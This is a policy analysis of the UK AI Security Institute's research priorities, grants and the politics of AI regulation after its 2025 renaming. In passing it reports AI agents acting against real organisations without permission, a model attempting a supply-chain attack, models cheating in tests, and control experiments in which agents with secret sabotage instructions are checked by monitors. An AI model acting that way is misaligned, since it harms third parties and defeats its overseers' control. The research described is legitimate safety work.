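The table puts each post in one group, based on the main subject of its title and short summary. Misuse covers weapons, crime and cyber-attacks, including tests of how well a model can hack. Loss of control covers models that act against instructions, and ways to align or contain them. Technical safeguards are defences against people who try to break or tamper with a model. Societal effects are those on users, voters, workers and institutions, and bias means unfair treatment of groups of people. The general group contains everything else, such as software tools, partnerships and tests that span several subjects.

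| Main subject | Before (25 posts) | After (72 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 1 (4%) | 12 (17%) |
| Loss of control | 2 (8%) | 18 (25%) |
| Technical safeguards | 1 (4%) | 7 (10%) |
| Societal effects | 2 (8%) | 8 (11%) |
| Bias | 0 | 0 |
| General | 19 (76%) | 27 (38%) |

Posts on loss of control increased most, from two in about a year before the renaming to 18 in about 20 months after it. Posts on misuse also increased sharply, mostly because the institute began publishing separate posts on the hacking abilities of particular models. In 2024 it usually reported on several dangers at once, so most of its early work on misuse is counted in the general group.

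Posts on societal effects rose slightly as a share of all posts, and the institute wrote them roughly twice as often as before. Without the general posts, however, their share fell from two in six to eight in 45, or from 33 to 18 per cent, though six posts are too few to support much of a conclusion. Societal work probably grew in absolute terms, but more slowly than work on loss of control and misuse.

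There is one possible sign of a later decline. The institute posted on a societal subject on 8 June 2026, but none of its next 18 posts, up to late October, covered such a subject. The gap may simply reflect the serious security incidents of those months.

Some posts could reasonably go in another group. Models that cheat in tests count here as a control problem, for example, but could also count as a measurement problem. Moving a handful of such posts would change some percentages by several points, but there would still be no posts on bias.

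The lack of posts on bias before February 2025 supports Kyle's claim that he was describing what the team already did, at least as far as published work goes. He ruled out a subject that the institute had planned to study in 2023 but had apparently not begun to publish on.

### The teams after the renaming

Three months after Munich, AISI's *Our Research Agenda* set out eleven areas of work. Three were about misuse (cyber-attacks, dangerous science and crime) and three were about loss of control (autonomous systems, control and alignment). Two were about society, two were about how to measure what models can do, and one was about safeguards. None covered bias or discrimination.

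One of the two societal areas was new. AISI described "societal resilience" as a research activity begun in 2025, which is not what one would expect from a body that was withdrawing from the subject. In AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*, published that summer, the team chose four priorities:

- people relying too heavily on AI for critical decisions, such as running an energy grid
- emotional dependence on AI companions, especially among the young
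- fraud and other crime
- instability in financial markets as AI agents react to one another

It was also interested in AI's effects on jobs, public information, education, healthcare and justice, but did not make these priorities.

The criminal misuse team, which Kyle had announced with the new name, started with a fairly simple method in which the institute and government partners wrote requests for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from a company without alerting its auditors. The institute reworded the requests many times, gave them to a range of models, and had another model grade each answer as a refusal, an insubstantial reply or substantial help. The institute acknowledged that these tests used only text, allowed only one attempt and measured whether models would help. The tests could not show whether a criminal would succeed with the advice.

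Three of the 12 misuse posts after the renaming came from this line of work: an introduction to it, an account of the institute's efforts against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and a method for testing how much AI helps with fraud and cybercrime. Some of the crimes the new team studied, such as embezzlement, hardly threaten the state. The team therefore widened the institute's remit to include crimes that ordinary people suffer, while Kyle was narrowing it in another respect.

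### Where the grants went

The institute's grants give a less favourable picture of its societal work. In October 2024, under its old name, it opened an £8.5 million programme of systemic safety grants, meant to protect services and institutions that were adopting AI. According to the government's announcement, *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the first phase would use £4 million and later phases would use the rest. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) included an entry on a second phase.

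The first phase went ahead, and the institute announced the winners seven weeks after the renaming. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that more than 300 applicants competed, outside reviewers shortlisted 82, and the institute chose 20 based on a panel's assessments. Each could receive up to £200,000. The projects included AI risk training for union members, use of AI agents in judicial decisions, oversight of AI in clinics, and privacy in wearable devices. Another examined how AI-made disinformation during a security incident could lead to public disorder.

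These projects cover much more than a typical security programme, so the new name did not stop the institute from funding broader work. None of the 20 titles mentions bias, discrimination or fairness, although a study of judicial decisions could well cover these topics.

There is no public sign of the second phase. By September 2025 AISI had closed the programme to applications, and its grants page listed the 20 projects as under way but mentioned no further round. On the published figures, about £4.5 million of the money promised for systemic safety never reached a second set of projects, and ministers have not explained why.

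The £5 million Challenge Fund opened in March 2025, a month before the institute named the 20 winners of the earlier programme. The two programmes' budgets were similar, so the money may have moved from one to the other, but no published document shows that it did. The new fund offered between £50,000 and £200,000 per project, enough for 25 to 100 projects, and concentrated on four AI security challenges. AISI normally paid only after a project had finished and it had approved the final report, which may have discouraged small charities.

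Researchers could still get money for societal research from the Challenge Fund, although it was set up for security. The societal resilience team used the fund to pay for work on its four priorities, including emotional dependence on chatbots, and invited anyone studying AI's societal risks to apply.

The largest programme, the Alignment Project, addresses loss of control by paying for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. In February 2026 AISI announced the first 60 projects and said that new partners had brought the programme's total funding to £27 million. Some of that money comes from outside the British government, so the total doesn't directly measure ministers' priorities. Still, it is more than three times what the systemic programme was meant to receive, and nearly seven times the value of the phase that took place.

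### Persuasion, politics and emotional reliance

The institute's best-known societal research is about persuasion. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments in which almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with AI models. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues, and compared people who had talked to a persuasive model with a control group.

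Extra training in persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructions about how to argue made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered less, as did using a bigger model. The researchers also checked more than 466,000 of the models' factual claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, apparently because the models persuaded people by giving them a lot of information, some of it wrong.

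A related study, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, tested whether chatbots misinform voters. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 people in Britain and estimated that up to 13 per cent of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election. They then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people and found that talking to a chatbot improved knowledge of political facts about as much as searching the internet did.

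The institute published this result even though it was reassuring. A body interested only in threats would have had less reason to run the study or publicise it. But the trials did not cover chatbots instructed to mislead, so they don't contradict the findings on persuasion.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which drew on two years of its tests, also covered emotional reliance on AI. In a survey of just over 2,000 British adults, a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4 per cent did so every day. The institute also examined posts in a large online community for users of AI companions. When the service failed, some users described withdrawal symptoms, such as anxiety and disturbed sleep.

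The survey measures use, and most of that third may depend very little on chatbots. Members of a forum about AI companions are likely to be among the most attached users, so their distress is weak evidence of how common dependence is. But dependence is the kind of harm that critics feared the institute would stop studying, and the institute's most prominent publication covered it ten months after the renaming.

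AISI continued this work in 2026 by studying how the wording of a question affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It also built a five-language test of whether AI systems admit to being AI, and analysed 177,000 tools that AI agents use, to find out what people were using agents for.

### Which subjects fit under security

The persuasion work may have survived because it is easy to describe as security. A chatbot that can shift opinions on hundreds of issues would be useful to a hostile state during an election. AISI made similar connections in its agenda, where it warned that large-scale manipulation could cause social instability, said its expertise on influence would help it assess cyber-attacks that rely on deceiving people, and called the manipulation of humans a critical link in the chain leading to loss of control.

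Most of the societal resilience team's priorities can also be described as security problems. Fraud is a crime, overreliance on AI becomes a security risk when the AI runs an energy grid, and financial instability has national consequences. The team even presented emotional dependence partly as a weakness others could exploit, since users who are attached to an AI are easier to manipulate.

This explanation has limits. The persuasion team was already studying people's reactions to human-like chatbots in September 2024, so it did not need the security label to begin. In 2026, AISI advertised a job on the team that involved identifying risks to people's "agency and wellbeing". Research on sycophancy in everyday conversation, or on whether a chatbot's advice leaves people happier, has no clear link to security. The institute seems to have had room to study some topics because its scientists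 thought them important.

Biased outputs seem harder for the institute to study this way. Suppose a chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write in a regional dialect. Nobody has attacked anything, no criminal benefits, and its operators have not lost control of the system. If a foreign government had secretly trained the model to mislead the same people, the institute could investigate that as sabotage, even though the harm to them would be much the same.

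The institute can study differences between groups when it treats them as differences in vulnerability. In one of its experiments, people and an AI system play a game in which a detective tries to tell from a conversation whether another player, who may be lying, is a man or a woman. The institute hoped the game would show whether some groups are easier for AI to deceive. Measuring who is easiest to deceive is similar to measuring who gets the worst answers, so a lack of methods can't explain why the institute measures only the first.

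Job loss fits only partly under security. In its agenda, the institute listed changes in the labour market as a threat to "economic stability", which makes unemployment sound like a national risk. Its published work on the subject, a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit in February 2026, measured how much AI raises productivity in common workplace tasks. The results are useful to a government that wants growth, but they do little to show who will lose their job. Effects on pupils' learning are also a poor fit for security. The institute named that problem in 2025 but has published no post devoted to it.

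The agenda is unclear about which risks fall within AISI's scope. In one passage, AISI said it considered whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm *or* threaten national security. In another, it described its chosen risks as those that could do both. Discrimination by a model that millions of people use could pass the first test but would probably fail the second.

The security remit also excludes some work that would help the economy. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help British companies become trusted testers of AI, but they say this would go beyond its remit as a "security research body" and require a deliberate political decision. Ministers have described the institute as good for growth but have given it little economic work beyond testing.

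### Loss of control under the security name

The institute continued to study AI systems escaping human control after its February 2025 press release, though some readers thought it had given up on the subject. Within three months of the release, it had published a method for testing ways of containing AI agents and a benchmark of whether a model could copy itself across the internet. Its agenda also covered systems well beyond any that existed at the time, and included how to keep a superintelligent system honest.

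The alignment team wanted mathematical proofs that a system would have some desired property if its training had run its full course. It also wanted experiments to check that training had gone that far. The control team assumed that alignment might fail. It built realistic copies of an AI company's computer systems, gave agents ordinary tasks alongside secret instructions to cause damage, and measured whether monitors caught them. Neither team's work depends on there being a criminal or a foreign enemy.

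By 2026 the subject had become less theoretical. During a routine cyber test, AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. The incident was also an embarrassing failure of the institute's own precautions, and it published changes to its testing environment afterwards. It later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra behaved this way in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

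These cases help explain why loss of control fitted easily under the new name. An agent that attacks a company's software is a cyber-security problem whether or not a person told it to. But the institute had been planning work on loss of control since at least August 2024, when it described how developers might argue that a more advanced model was safe. Models then became much more capable of acting on their own. There is little reason to think the security name caused this work to grow, though it evidently did not prevent the growth.

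The clearest evidence is a four-page letter that the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent to Burnham on 29 November 2026. They reported that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They were very unsure how far this would go, but said it might even lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors thought this prospect had come much closer in recent months.

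The letter's central warning, described as a belief held with great uncertainty, was that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The letter also said that current safety techniques had significant limitations, and that there was no reliable evidence they would work for much more capable systems. Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

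According to the letter's figures on cyber-attacks, the length of task that AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then had improved faster still. The fall from eight months to under five means that task length grows more than fivefold in a year, instead of almost threefold.

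The figures support the first half of the warning, about the speed of progress, better than the second half, about control. They come from what AISI calls a narrow set of cyber tests, and a model can become better at hacking without becoming harder to control. The institute's work on monitoring and its own incident are more relevant to the second half. Even so, the heads of the renamed institute thought the danger serious enough to write to the prime minister, three years after the government had in 2023 described humanity losing control of AI as the least likely of the risks it listed.

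### The work that outsiders cannot count

Publication counts almost certainly understate the institute's work on misuse. AISI said in its agenda that it could not publish the full scope of its methods and aims, and it left out the details of its research on dangerous science. Only two of its blog posts are labelled as chemistry and biology, both from 26 October 2026, although it has tested models in those fields since at least 2024. Some test results also go only to allies, as Kyle had said in Munich. The institute may therefore spend more time on misuse than on loss of control, even though it publishes more posts about the latter.

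The blog also leaves out some public work. AISI's separate publications list includes an entry on alignment, dated 30 May 2026, that matches no blog post. Counting posts gives a post about a partnership the same weight as an experiment with tens of thousands of people. Staff and spending by team would be a much better measure, but the institute doesn't publish either.

Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the absence of published work on bias, because a finding that a model treats women or ethnic minorities unfairly is usually safe to publish, unlike a recipe for a pathogen. The institute could have passed such findings privately to the companies, but Kyle had said explicitly that it would not focus on bias, so it more likely did little or no work on the subject.

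The limit on studying other societal harms was weak and uneven. The institute created a team to study them, ran some of the largest experiments on AI persuasion and published findings that had little to do with national security. But it let the second phase of its systemic grants lapse, or at least never announced one. It gave most attention to harms that someone could exploit or that could spread through a whole system, and was less likely to study those that affect one applicant, patient or pupil at a time. The limit did not apply to loss of control, which by 2026 was the largest single subject in the institute's published work.

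## Who deals with bias and other societal harms outside the institute

When Kyle took bias out of the institute's work, he told Parliament, "My Department addresses these issues in other places" (Kyle, 2025). He named a grant competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and the department's work on AI assurance. Leaving work on bias to them rather than to a testing laboratory could have been sensible if they were well equipped for it.

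Critics often merge three complaints: that the institute stopped paying attention to societal harms, that the government lost capacity to deal with them elsewhere, and that people suffered as a result. The evidence for the first is mixed. Kyle excluded bias, but the institute had published little on it before, and it kept studying other societal subjects, such as persuasion. Whether the other two are justified depends on what happened outside the institute.

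### What the critics said in February 2025

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told reporters, in an article carried by The Independent, that he was "deeply concerned" about the explicit exclusion of bias. He objected partly because the government had promised to use the institute to tackle a range of harms to people and society, and it was now unclear whether the government had any other plan to tackle them. He also pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. Kyle himself had argued that people must trust AI before they will use it, but he had left out bias.

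Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, was more concerned about the data companies use to train models. He argued that if the government lost interest in that data, powerful internet platforms would make decisions that deserved democratic scrutiny. Kyle had not mentioned training data, but Dudfield had some reason to worry because the institute's 2023 plans had included ways to search it for bias.

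Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, welcomed signs that the institute might investigate the dangers of using frontier models in defence, including the risk that an enemy could extract sensitive data from a model trained on it. But she feared that superficial tests would give such systems a "clean chit" before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators kept well apart from industry partnerships. Restoring bias to the institute's remit would not address these concerns.

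Birtwistle's doubt about whether there was another plan is the easiest of these to check, starting with the competition Kyle named.

### The Fairness Innovation Challenge

The UK government opened the competition shortly before the 2023 Bletchley summit, offering up to £400,000 for no more than three projects. It eventually funded four, for just over £465,000. According to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), published that December, the competition ended in March 2025, so it had at most five weeks left when Kyle cited it to MPs on 24 February.

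The project closest to the institute's own work tested language models for bias in recruitment. Coefficient Systems, working with Bays Consulting, wrote eight CVs for each of four jobs, identical except for names that suggested different ethnic groups and sexes. The team then asked nine large language models to rank the candidates, 200 times per job for each model. It found racial and gender bias that varied with the job. One model tended to favour black candidates and women for a role in human resources, but Asian candidates and men for a senior software engineer. To compare the models, the team also calculated average disparate impact ratios, which compare how often a model selects people from different groups.

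The institute could run a test like this on each new model without access to any secrets, and the growth framing would justify it.

The other three projects examined more specialised systems:

- **Hospital patients.** King's College London studied a model that forecasts cardiac arrest on hospital wards, using more than 10,000 patient records. It did worse for patients with short records, such as younger people and emergency admissions, and women were under-represented in its training data. The researchers redesigned the model and added clinical guidelines.
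- **Students.** The Open University checked the system it uses to alert tutors to students who may be struggling. It found varying levels of gender and disability bias across its courses.
- **Financial news.** The Alan Turing Institute tested FinBERT, a model that judges whether financial text is positive or negative. It found no significant difference between texts about richer and poorer parts of the world, but the model was inconsistent on real news, and adding large numbers or a strongly positive statement could change its verdict.

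DSIT concluded that all four projects had found some bias, but FinBERT looks more unreliable than unfair. In the hospital project, clinicians agreed with the improved model in about 90 per cent of test cases. This does not prove that the model is fair, because the researchers had traced part of the bias to the way clinicians identify cardiac arrest in women.

The Open University's work is relevant to Kyle's remark that the institute should not decide what counts as bias, because the researchers had to choose between several mathematical definitions of fairness. They chose two. Statistical parity compares how often the system makes a given prediction about each group. Equal opportunity looks only at students who actually have the outcome being predicted, and asks whether the system identifies them equally well in each group. A system can pass one test and fail the other, so somebody has to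 judge which matters. The researchers considered which errors would harm students most, and then measured the results. This was difficult, but a team of scientists was able to do it.

The competition produced useful work for its price, including free software for testing recruitment tools, and the equality and data protection regulators learned from working with the teams. But its funding was less than 1 per cent of the institute's planned budget for 2025/26, and only the recruitment project compared a range of general-purpose language models, the kind of AI that the institute tests.

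Nothing appears to have replaced the competition. When an MP asked about gender bias in June 2025, the minister Feryal Clark replied on 1 July that the challenge had "recently concluded", according to Westminster Brief. That December, another MP asked about laws against bias built into chatbots. Narayan also cited the finished competition and named no successor, Westminster Brief reports. In a further answer on Westminster Brief, the government said that the institute's work on safeguards complemented the challenge. Ministers were now partly referring MPs back to the institute, after Kyle had referred them from it to the competition.

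### The break-up of the data ethics unit

The competition was the work of a government unit that no longer existed when Kyle cited it. Ministers founded the unit in 2018 as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. In February 2024 the Conservative government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, dropping "ethics" from its title a year before Kyle dropped "safety" from the institute's. The minister Murray (2025) told Parliament in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* that the renaming had not changed the unit's remit.

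On 22 January 2025 the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit announced in *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) that its staff were moving to other teams. Specialists in the responsible use of AI by public bodies joined the Government Digital Service, and those who studied public attitudes joined a team working on digital inclusion. The AI assurance staff, whose work Kyle had also cited, joined a new AI Opportunities Unit. DSIT made the change so that experts would sit close to the people driving the adoption of AI.

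The institute's renaming cannot have caused the unit's breakup, because the renaming came three weeks later. Both may have followed from the government's emphasis on growth, since ministers had accepted Clifford's plan for wider adoption of AI nine days before the unit's announcement. A name about adoption was evidently not enough to keep the unit together, since it lasted only 11 months after taking one. One case is weak evidence about whether a growth-friendly name protects a public body, especially as the unit had no role in security and ministers were merging several digital teams at the time.

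The government lost a single body whose main job was to notice problems of fairness across government and the economy. It is harder to say how much capacity it lost. The staff stayed in the department, but the unit's announcement doesn't give the number who moved or their budgets. An ethics specialist who works beside the people building a service may have more influence than one who writes guidance from another office, but may also find it harder to object when the whole team's job is to get AI into use.

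Assurance could make up for some of this, because an independent check may reveal that a system discriminates. On Westminster Brief in May 2026, Narayan named the growth of an assurance industry as one of three things the government was doing to make AI development responsible, along with the institute and regulation at the point of use. But assurance firms check only the systems they are paid to check, and a company that suspects its product is biased has some reason not to commission one.

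Ethics guidance was also reorganised that spring. In a letter to MPs, reported in the Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026), Murray said DSIT was "refocusing" its Data and AI Ethics Framework into the National Data Library. The framework advises public bodies on using data responsibly, and the library is a programme to make public data more useful. The existing guidance would stay online while staff concentrated on the technical systems for sharing data. Murray's reason was that people without a safety net suffer most when old government computer systems fail. DSIT was also closing several of its own AI pilots, so it was not simply choosing AI over ethics, and it continued to extend a mandatory standard for recording the algorithms that public bodies use.

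When Burnham broke up DSIT two months later, he moved the institute to the Cabinet Office and sent the work on online harms and information resilience, which includes the response to disinformation, to the culture department. Narayan had been responsible for both AI and online safety, and had told MPs how the institute shared its knowledge with Ofcom, the communications regulator. That cooperation can continue, but it now has to happen across departments.

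### The human rights committee's report

The Joint Committee on Human Rights made the fullest examination of the gaps all this left. The committee has six members from each House, drawn from the Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat parties and the crossbenches. It began its inquiry in July 2025 and published its report in September 2026, after receiving more than 70 written submissions and holding ten sessions of oral evidence with academics, campaigners, technology companies, regulators and Narayan. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) counts 59 findings in the report, 20 of them formal recommendations.

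The committee complained that the government had concentrated on growth and, among the risks, on national security. Critics of the renaming said much the same. One witness had made the point more bluntly in evidence on the UK Parliament website, calling the government's public position on AI "uncritical and deregulatory" and noting that its opportunities plan did not mention human rights. But the committee started work five months after Kyle's speech and assessed the law as it stood, so it did not measure whether protection had been better before the speech.

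The main proposal in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) was a dedicated AI law with a single, independent regulator. The regulator would take complaints, monitor harms, write codes of practice and punish companies that broke the rules. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could use them, while a tool for planning parties or shopping would face lighter duties. The committee did not think this would have to hold back growth where AI could be used safely.

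The government's reply was due on 14 November 2026. In the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), ten campaigners and researchers complained that it had not appeared. The group was still publicising the letter on 1 December. The signatories suspected that the delay reflected a habit of overlooking human rights, though the delay alone does not show that the government had refused to reply.

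### Whether existing regulators are enough

There is a good case for leaving bias to others. Someone who can design a test for bioweapons knowledge does not necessarily understand discrimination law, and DSIT's findings from the challenge warned that some technical fixes for bias could count as unlawful positive discrimination. A narrow task may also help with recruitment. When Onwurah asked why the institute had changed its name, Narayan gave what he called second-hand information. He said that AI increasingly had national security implications, and that he was sure the name also affected the institute's ability to attract particular kinds of talent (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

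Narayan's broader defence was that the law already applies to AI. An employer who discriminates is liable whether a manager or a machine made the decision. Ministers can also fill gaps in the law. For example, some chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act because they didn't connect users with each other or search the web, so the government sought powers to bring them in.

The regulators gave this view some support when they appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026. Ofcom had about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, was about to gain the power to demand technical reports on how companies build and test their systems. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, said that on bias she lacked capacity more than powers. None of the three called outright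 for a single AI regulator, and Stephenson thought the government should first fund the existing ones properly.

Her own budget shows how far it is from doing so. It had been £17.1 million since 2012, when that was thought the minimum necessary for the commission's legal duties. She described the freeze as a 35 per cent cut. The commission enforces equality law across Great Britain on about a quarter of what the government planned to give the institute in 2025/26. In their response to Clifford's plan, ministers had promised to discuss regulators' future needs before the 2025 Spending Review, but Stephenson said they had not done so with the commission. She was arguing for her own organisation, but a frozen budget is strong evidence of weak capacity. The freeze began more than a decade before the institute was renamed, so it is poor evidence against the renaming.

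Some gaps exist because of the law, and more money would not fill them. Ofcom's Andrew Breeze told the committee that misinformation which is legal and not harmful to children is outside Ofcom's powers, and that he knew of no other British body that regulates it. Parliament chose not to cover most legal content when it passed the Online Safety Act. Creating a new regulator would not settle the disagreement about free speech behind that choice.

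Nobody seems to have looked for gaps across the whole economy, either. According to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, at least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI and none is dedicated to it. Onwurah asked Narayan whether the government had completed the analysis of regulatory gaps that MPs had requested in 2023. Narayan said he had not seen a single review of that kind and that ministers looked for problems harm by harm. This works tolerably well for visible harms, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide, but less well for discrimination, because an applicant rejected by software may never learn that software was involved.

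The most serious gap for the institute's remit is timing, because equality and data protection regulators usually act after a company has put a system into use. None of the three at the hearing could refuse to approve a new product. Narayan told the committee that the institute made up for this by examining models before release. That is a fair answer for cyber-attacks and weapons, but not for bias, which the institute does not test for. A model that ranks job applicants unfairly can therefore pass from its developer to thousands of employers without any public body having checked it.

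The employers would then carry much of the legal risk. The committee found that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that use their systems, and that those businesses are often less able to find faults. Coefficient's review of recruitment software found that many tools are so opaque that outsiders cannot examine or challenge their decisions. An employer could therefore be liable for discrimination it had no practical way of detecting.

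### Harm to people

The committee heard about real and often well-documented harms, including sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, profiling that disproportionately affects black and minority ethnic prisoners, and software that flags workers for discipline without good reason. Stephenson gave the Joint Committee on Human Rights figures for some others. A Home Office report of November 2025 found that facial recognition on the police national database produced false matches for black women at rates of up to 9.9 per cent. When the tax authority tried to identify people claiming child benefit after leaving the country, 63 per cent of those in the cases she described had not left permanently. The travel data had missed the return of some who came home across the Irish land border.

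She also described an Uber Eats driver who could not log in to work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him. The software was worse at recognising black faces. He could not have afforded to go to court without the commission's help, which suggests that others in his position lose the work.

The police forces, tax authority and delivery company in these cases were using specialised systems, some of them for years before 2025, while the institute tests general-purpose models. The institute's new name is therefore not to blame. Even if the institute had carried out all its 2023 plans, it would probably never have examined the driver's login screen. Deepfakes are a partial exception, since general-purpose models can make them. But the institute's criminal misuse team was already working on images of child sexual abuse, so the security remit covers at least part of that problem.

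The recruitment experiment comes closer to a harm that the institute might have prevented. It tested the same broad type of model, and the bias it found could affect many people if employers used those models to sort applications. But the experiment used invented applicants. No published case shows a real person losing a job, a loan or a benefit because of a bias that the institute would have caught under its old remit. Such a case would be hard to find, because someone would need to have tested the model.

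## Whether the framing weakened the case for binding rules

Britain's equality and data protection regulators usually act after a company has deployed an AI system. In 2024 Labour promised a law that would apply earlier, to the few companies developing the most powerful models. By December 2026 ministers had not introduced it. Some critics suspect presenting the institute's work as security and growth made the law easier to delay.

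### The promised law and ministers' changing explanations

Labour promised binding rules in its manifesto and repeated the promise in the King's Speech of July 2024, without committing to a bill. The renaming did not end the plan. On 31 March 2025, six weeks after Munich, the minister Feryal Clark answered an MP's question about giving the institute regulatory powers by saying that the government had a clear "ambition" to legislate for the most powerful AI systems and would consult the public "in due course", as Parallel Parliament records. She used the institute's new name in the same answer, so she evidently saw no conflict between a security institute and a law.

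By July Clark had stopped mentioning a bill. In the answer that left most AI systems to existing regulators, she began by calling AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and said that well-designed regulation could speed up adoption. In October Lloyd repeated the point about regulators and added that the institute was researching the most serious risks.

Neither minister addressed the gap Labour had promised to fill. If a bank uses a chatbot to advise customers, the financial regulator can punish the bank for bad advice. That does little to control how the developer trained the model or how securely the developer contains experimental versions. Labour had promised rules for a handful of developers, and a policy for "most AI systems" doesn't show whether those developers need them.

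Kanishka Narayan, who later spoke for the government on AI, relied more on the institute's record. In a Commons debate in December 2025, he cited the institute's tests of more than 30 models (Parallel Parliament, *ai safety*, 2025). He also pointed to a new offence covering AI models designed for child sexual abuse, so ministers were willing to legislate on AI when the harm was specific.

In May 2026 the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked Narayan, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?" Narayan answered with evidence about growth. According to Westminster Brief, he said that the government had a clear strategy and had delivered 75 per cent of its AI Opportunities Action Plan, and that technology was reviving productivity.

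He became more open to legislation that summer. In July he told MPs that he was "not at all ruling out" a statutory basis for testing, and in August he told Reuters that Britain would consider regulation if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Yet around the time of Labour's conference he said that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). At the end of November, Burnham said that countries should agree common principles before Britain passed its own law.

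In 20 months, ministers had gone from refining their proposals to trusting existing regulators, then to stressing the success of voluntary testing, and then to waiting for other countries. New ministers and new events account for some of this. But the decision stayed the same each time the reasons changed, so the stated reasons are probably not the whole explanation.

### How the framing could have made a law less likely

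The argument that the framing weakened the case for a law has four premises:

1. Security work on AI takes place in confidence between the institute and the companies.
2. The institute depends on the companies' goodwill.
3. Ministers avoid laws that might cost them that goodwill.
4. Ministers treat the institute's existence as proof that the risk is under control, so a law seems less urgent.

Confidentiality is easy to document, but it does not depend on the word "security". Ministers have refused to say which companies gave early access to their latest models, and Kyle said in Munich that some results would go only to allies. Companies would want to protect commercial secrets from a safety institute too. In November 2026 Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe.

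The institute also clearly depends on goodwill, and ministers describe this dependence as a strength. Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee in July that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had a legal right to test models before release. He said Britain had access because of its "state capacity" rather than regulation. The dependence dates from 2023, before the institute was renamed.

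There is less evidence that ministers avoided a law for fear of losing access. At the same hearing, Narayan asked what the reason was for switching from a mechanism that worked, and said that any change should be judged on whether it would still produce that access. This is a reason for caution about legislation, but he did not say that any company had threatened to withdraw. In November, Burnham said that some people in the AI companies had told the government that "intervention is needed". They may have meant an international agreement rather than a British statute, but they were not warning the government against intervening.

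A law could still delay AI releases or keep them out of Britain. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies released 7 per cent of models later in Britain than in the United States, or not at all. The share was 11 per cent in the European Union, which has a dedicated AI law. Regulation might explain the difference, but Britain missed or waited for some models without such a law, so other obstacles must matter as well.

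Ministers have often cited the institute as proof that they are managing the risk. When an MP argued in the May exchange that voluntary commitments made through the institute were insufficient, Narayan listed some existing laws and then cited the institute again. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds objected that testing before release had not stopped Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. Narayan answered that some of those images were already illegal. Ministers have never announced an agreement with xAI, so Dodds's example is a poor test of the institute's skill, but it shows how much a voluntary system can leave out.

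Even if all four premises were true, they would mostly count against the institute's voluntary design. An AI Safety Institute with the same staff and lack of powers could have given ministers the same excuse. The framing itself would be at fault only if it weakened the case for binding rules more than the voluntary design alone would have.

The security framing may also have encouraged a preference for defence over regulation. In July the MP Charlie Maynard quoted a government report warning that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms" without intervention. Narayan replied that the existential scenario was unlikely but that he took it very seriously. He then argued for understanding the models better, investing more and making society more resilient. He said Britain could not stop capable Chinese models from spreading, so it had to think about "understanding, mitigating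 and adapting, rather than simply containing".

If an attack could come from any model in the world, protecting hospitals and power stations guards against all of them, while a British law might restrain only the developers that obey it. This supports strengthening defences, but it is a weak reason to leave those developers without legal duties. By Narayan's own account, the institute was testing the main closed models from three Western companies, the ones a law would be most likely to influence.

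The growth framing probably did more than the security framing to weaken the case for binding rules. Clark turned to economic opportunity in the answer that no longer mentioned the bill, and Narayan turned to productivity when an MP asked where the bill was. Neither minister said a law would damage growth, but both used growth to change the subject, which can delay a law without anyone having to argue against it.

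### Using the same framings to demand a law

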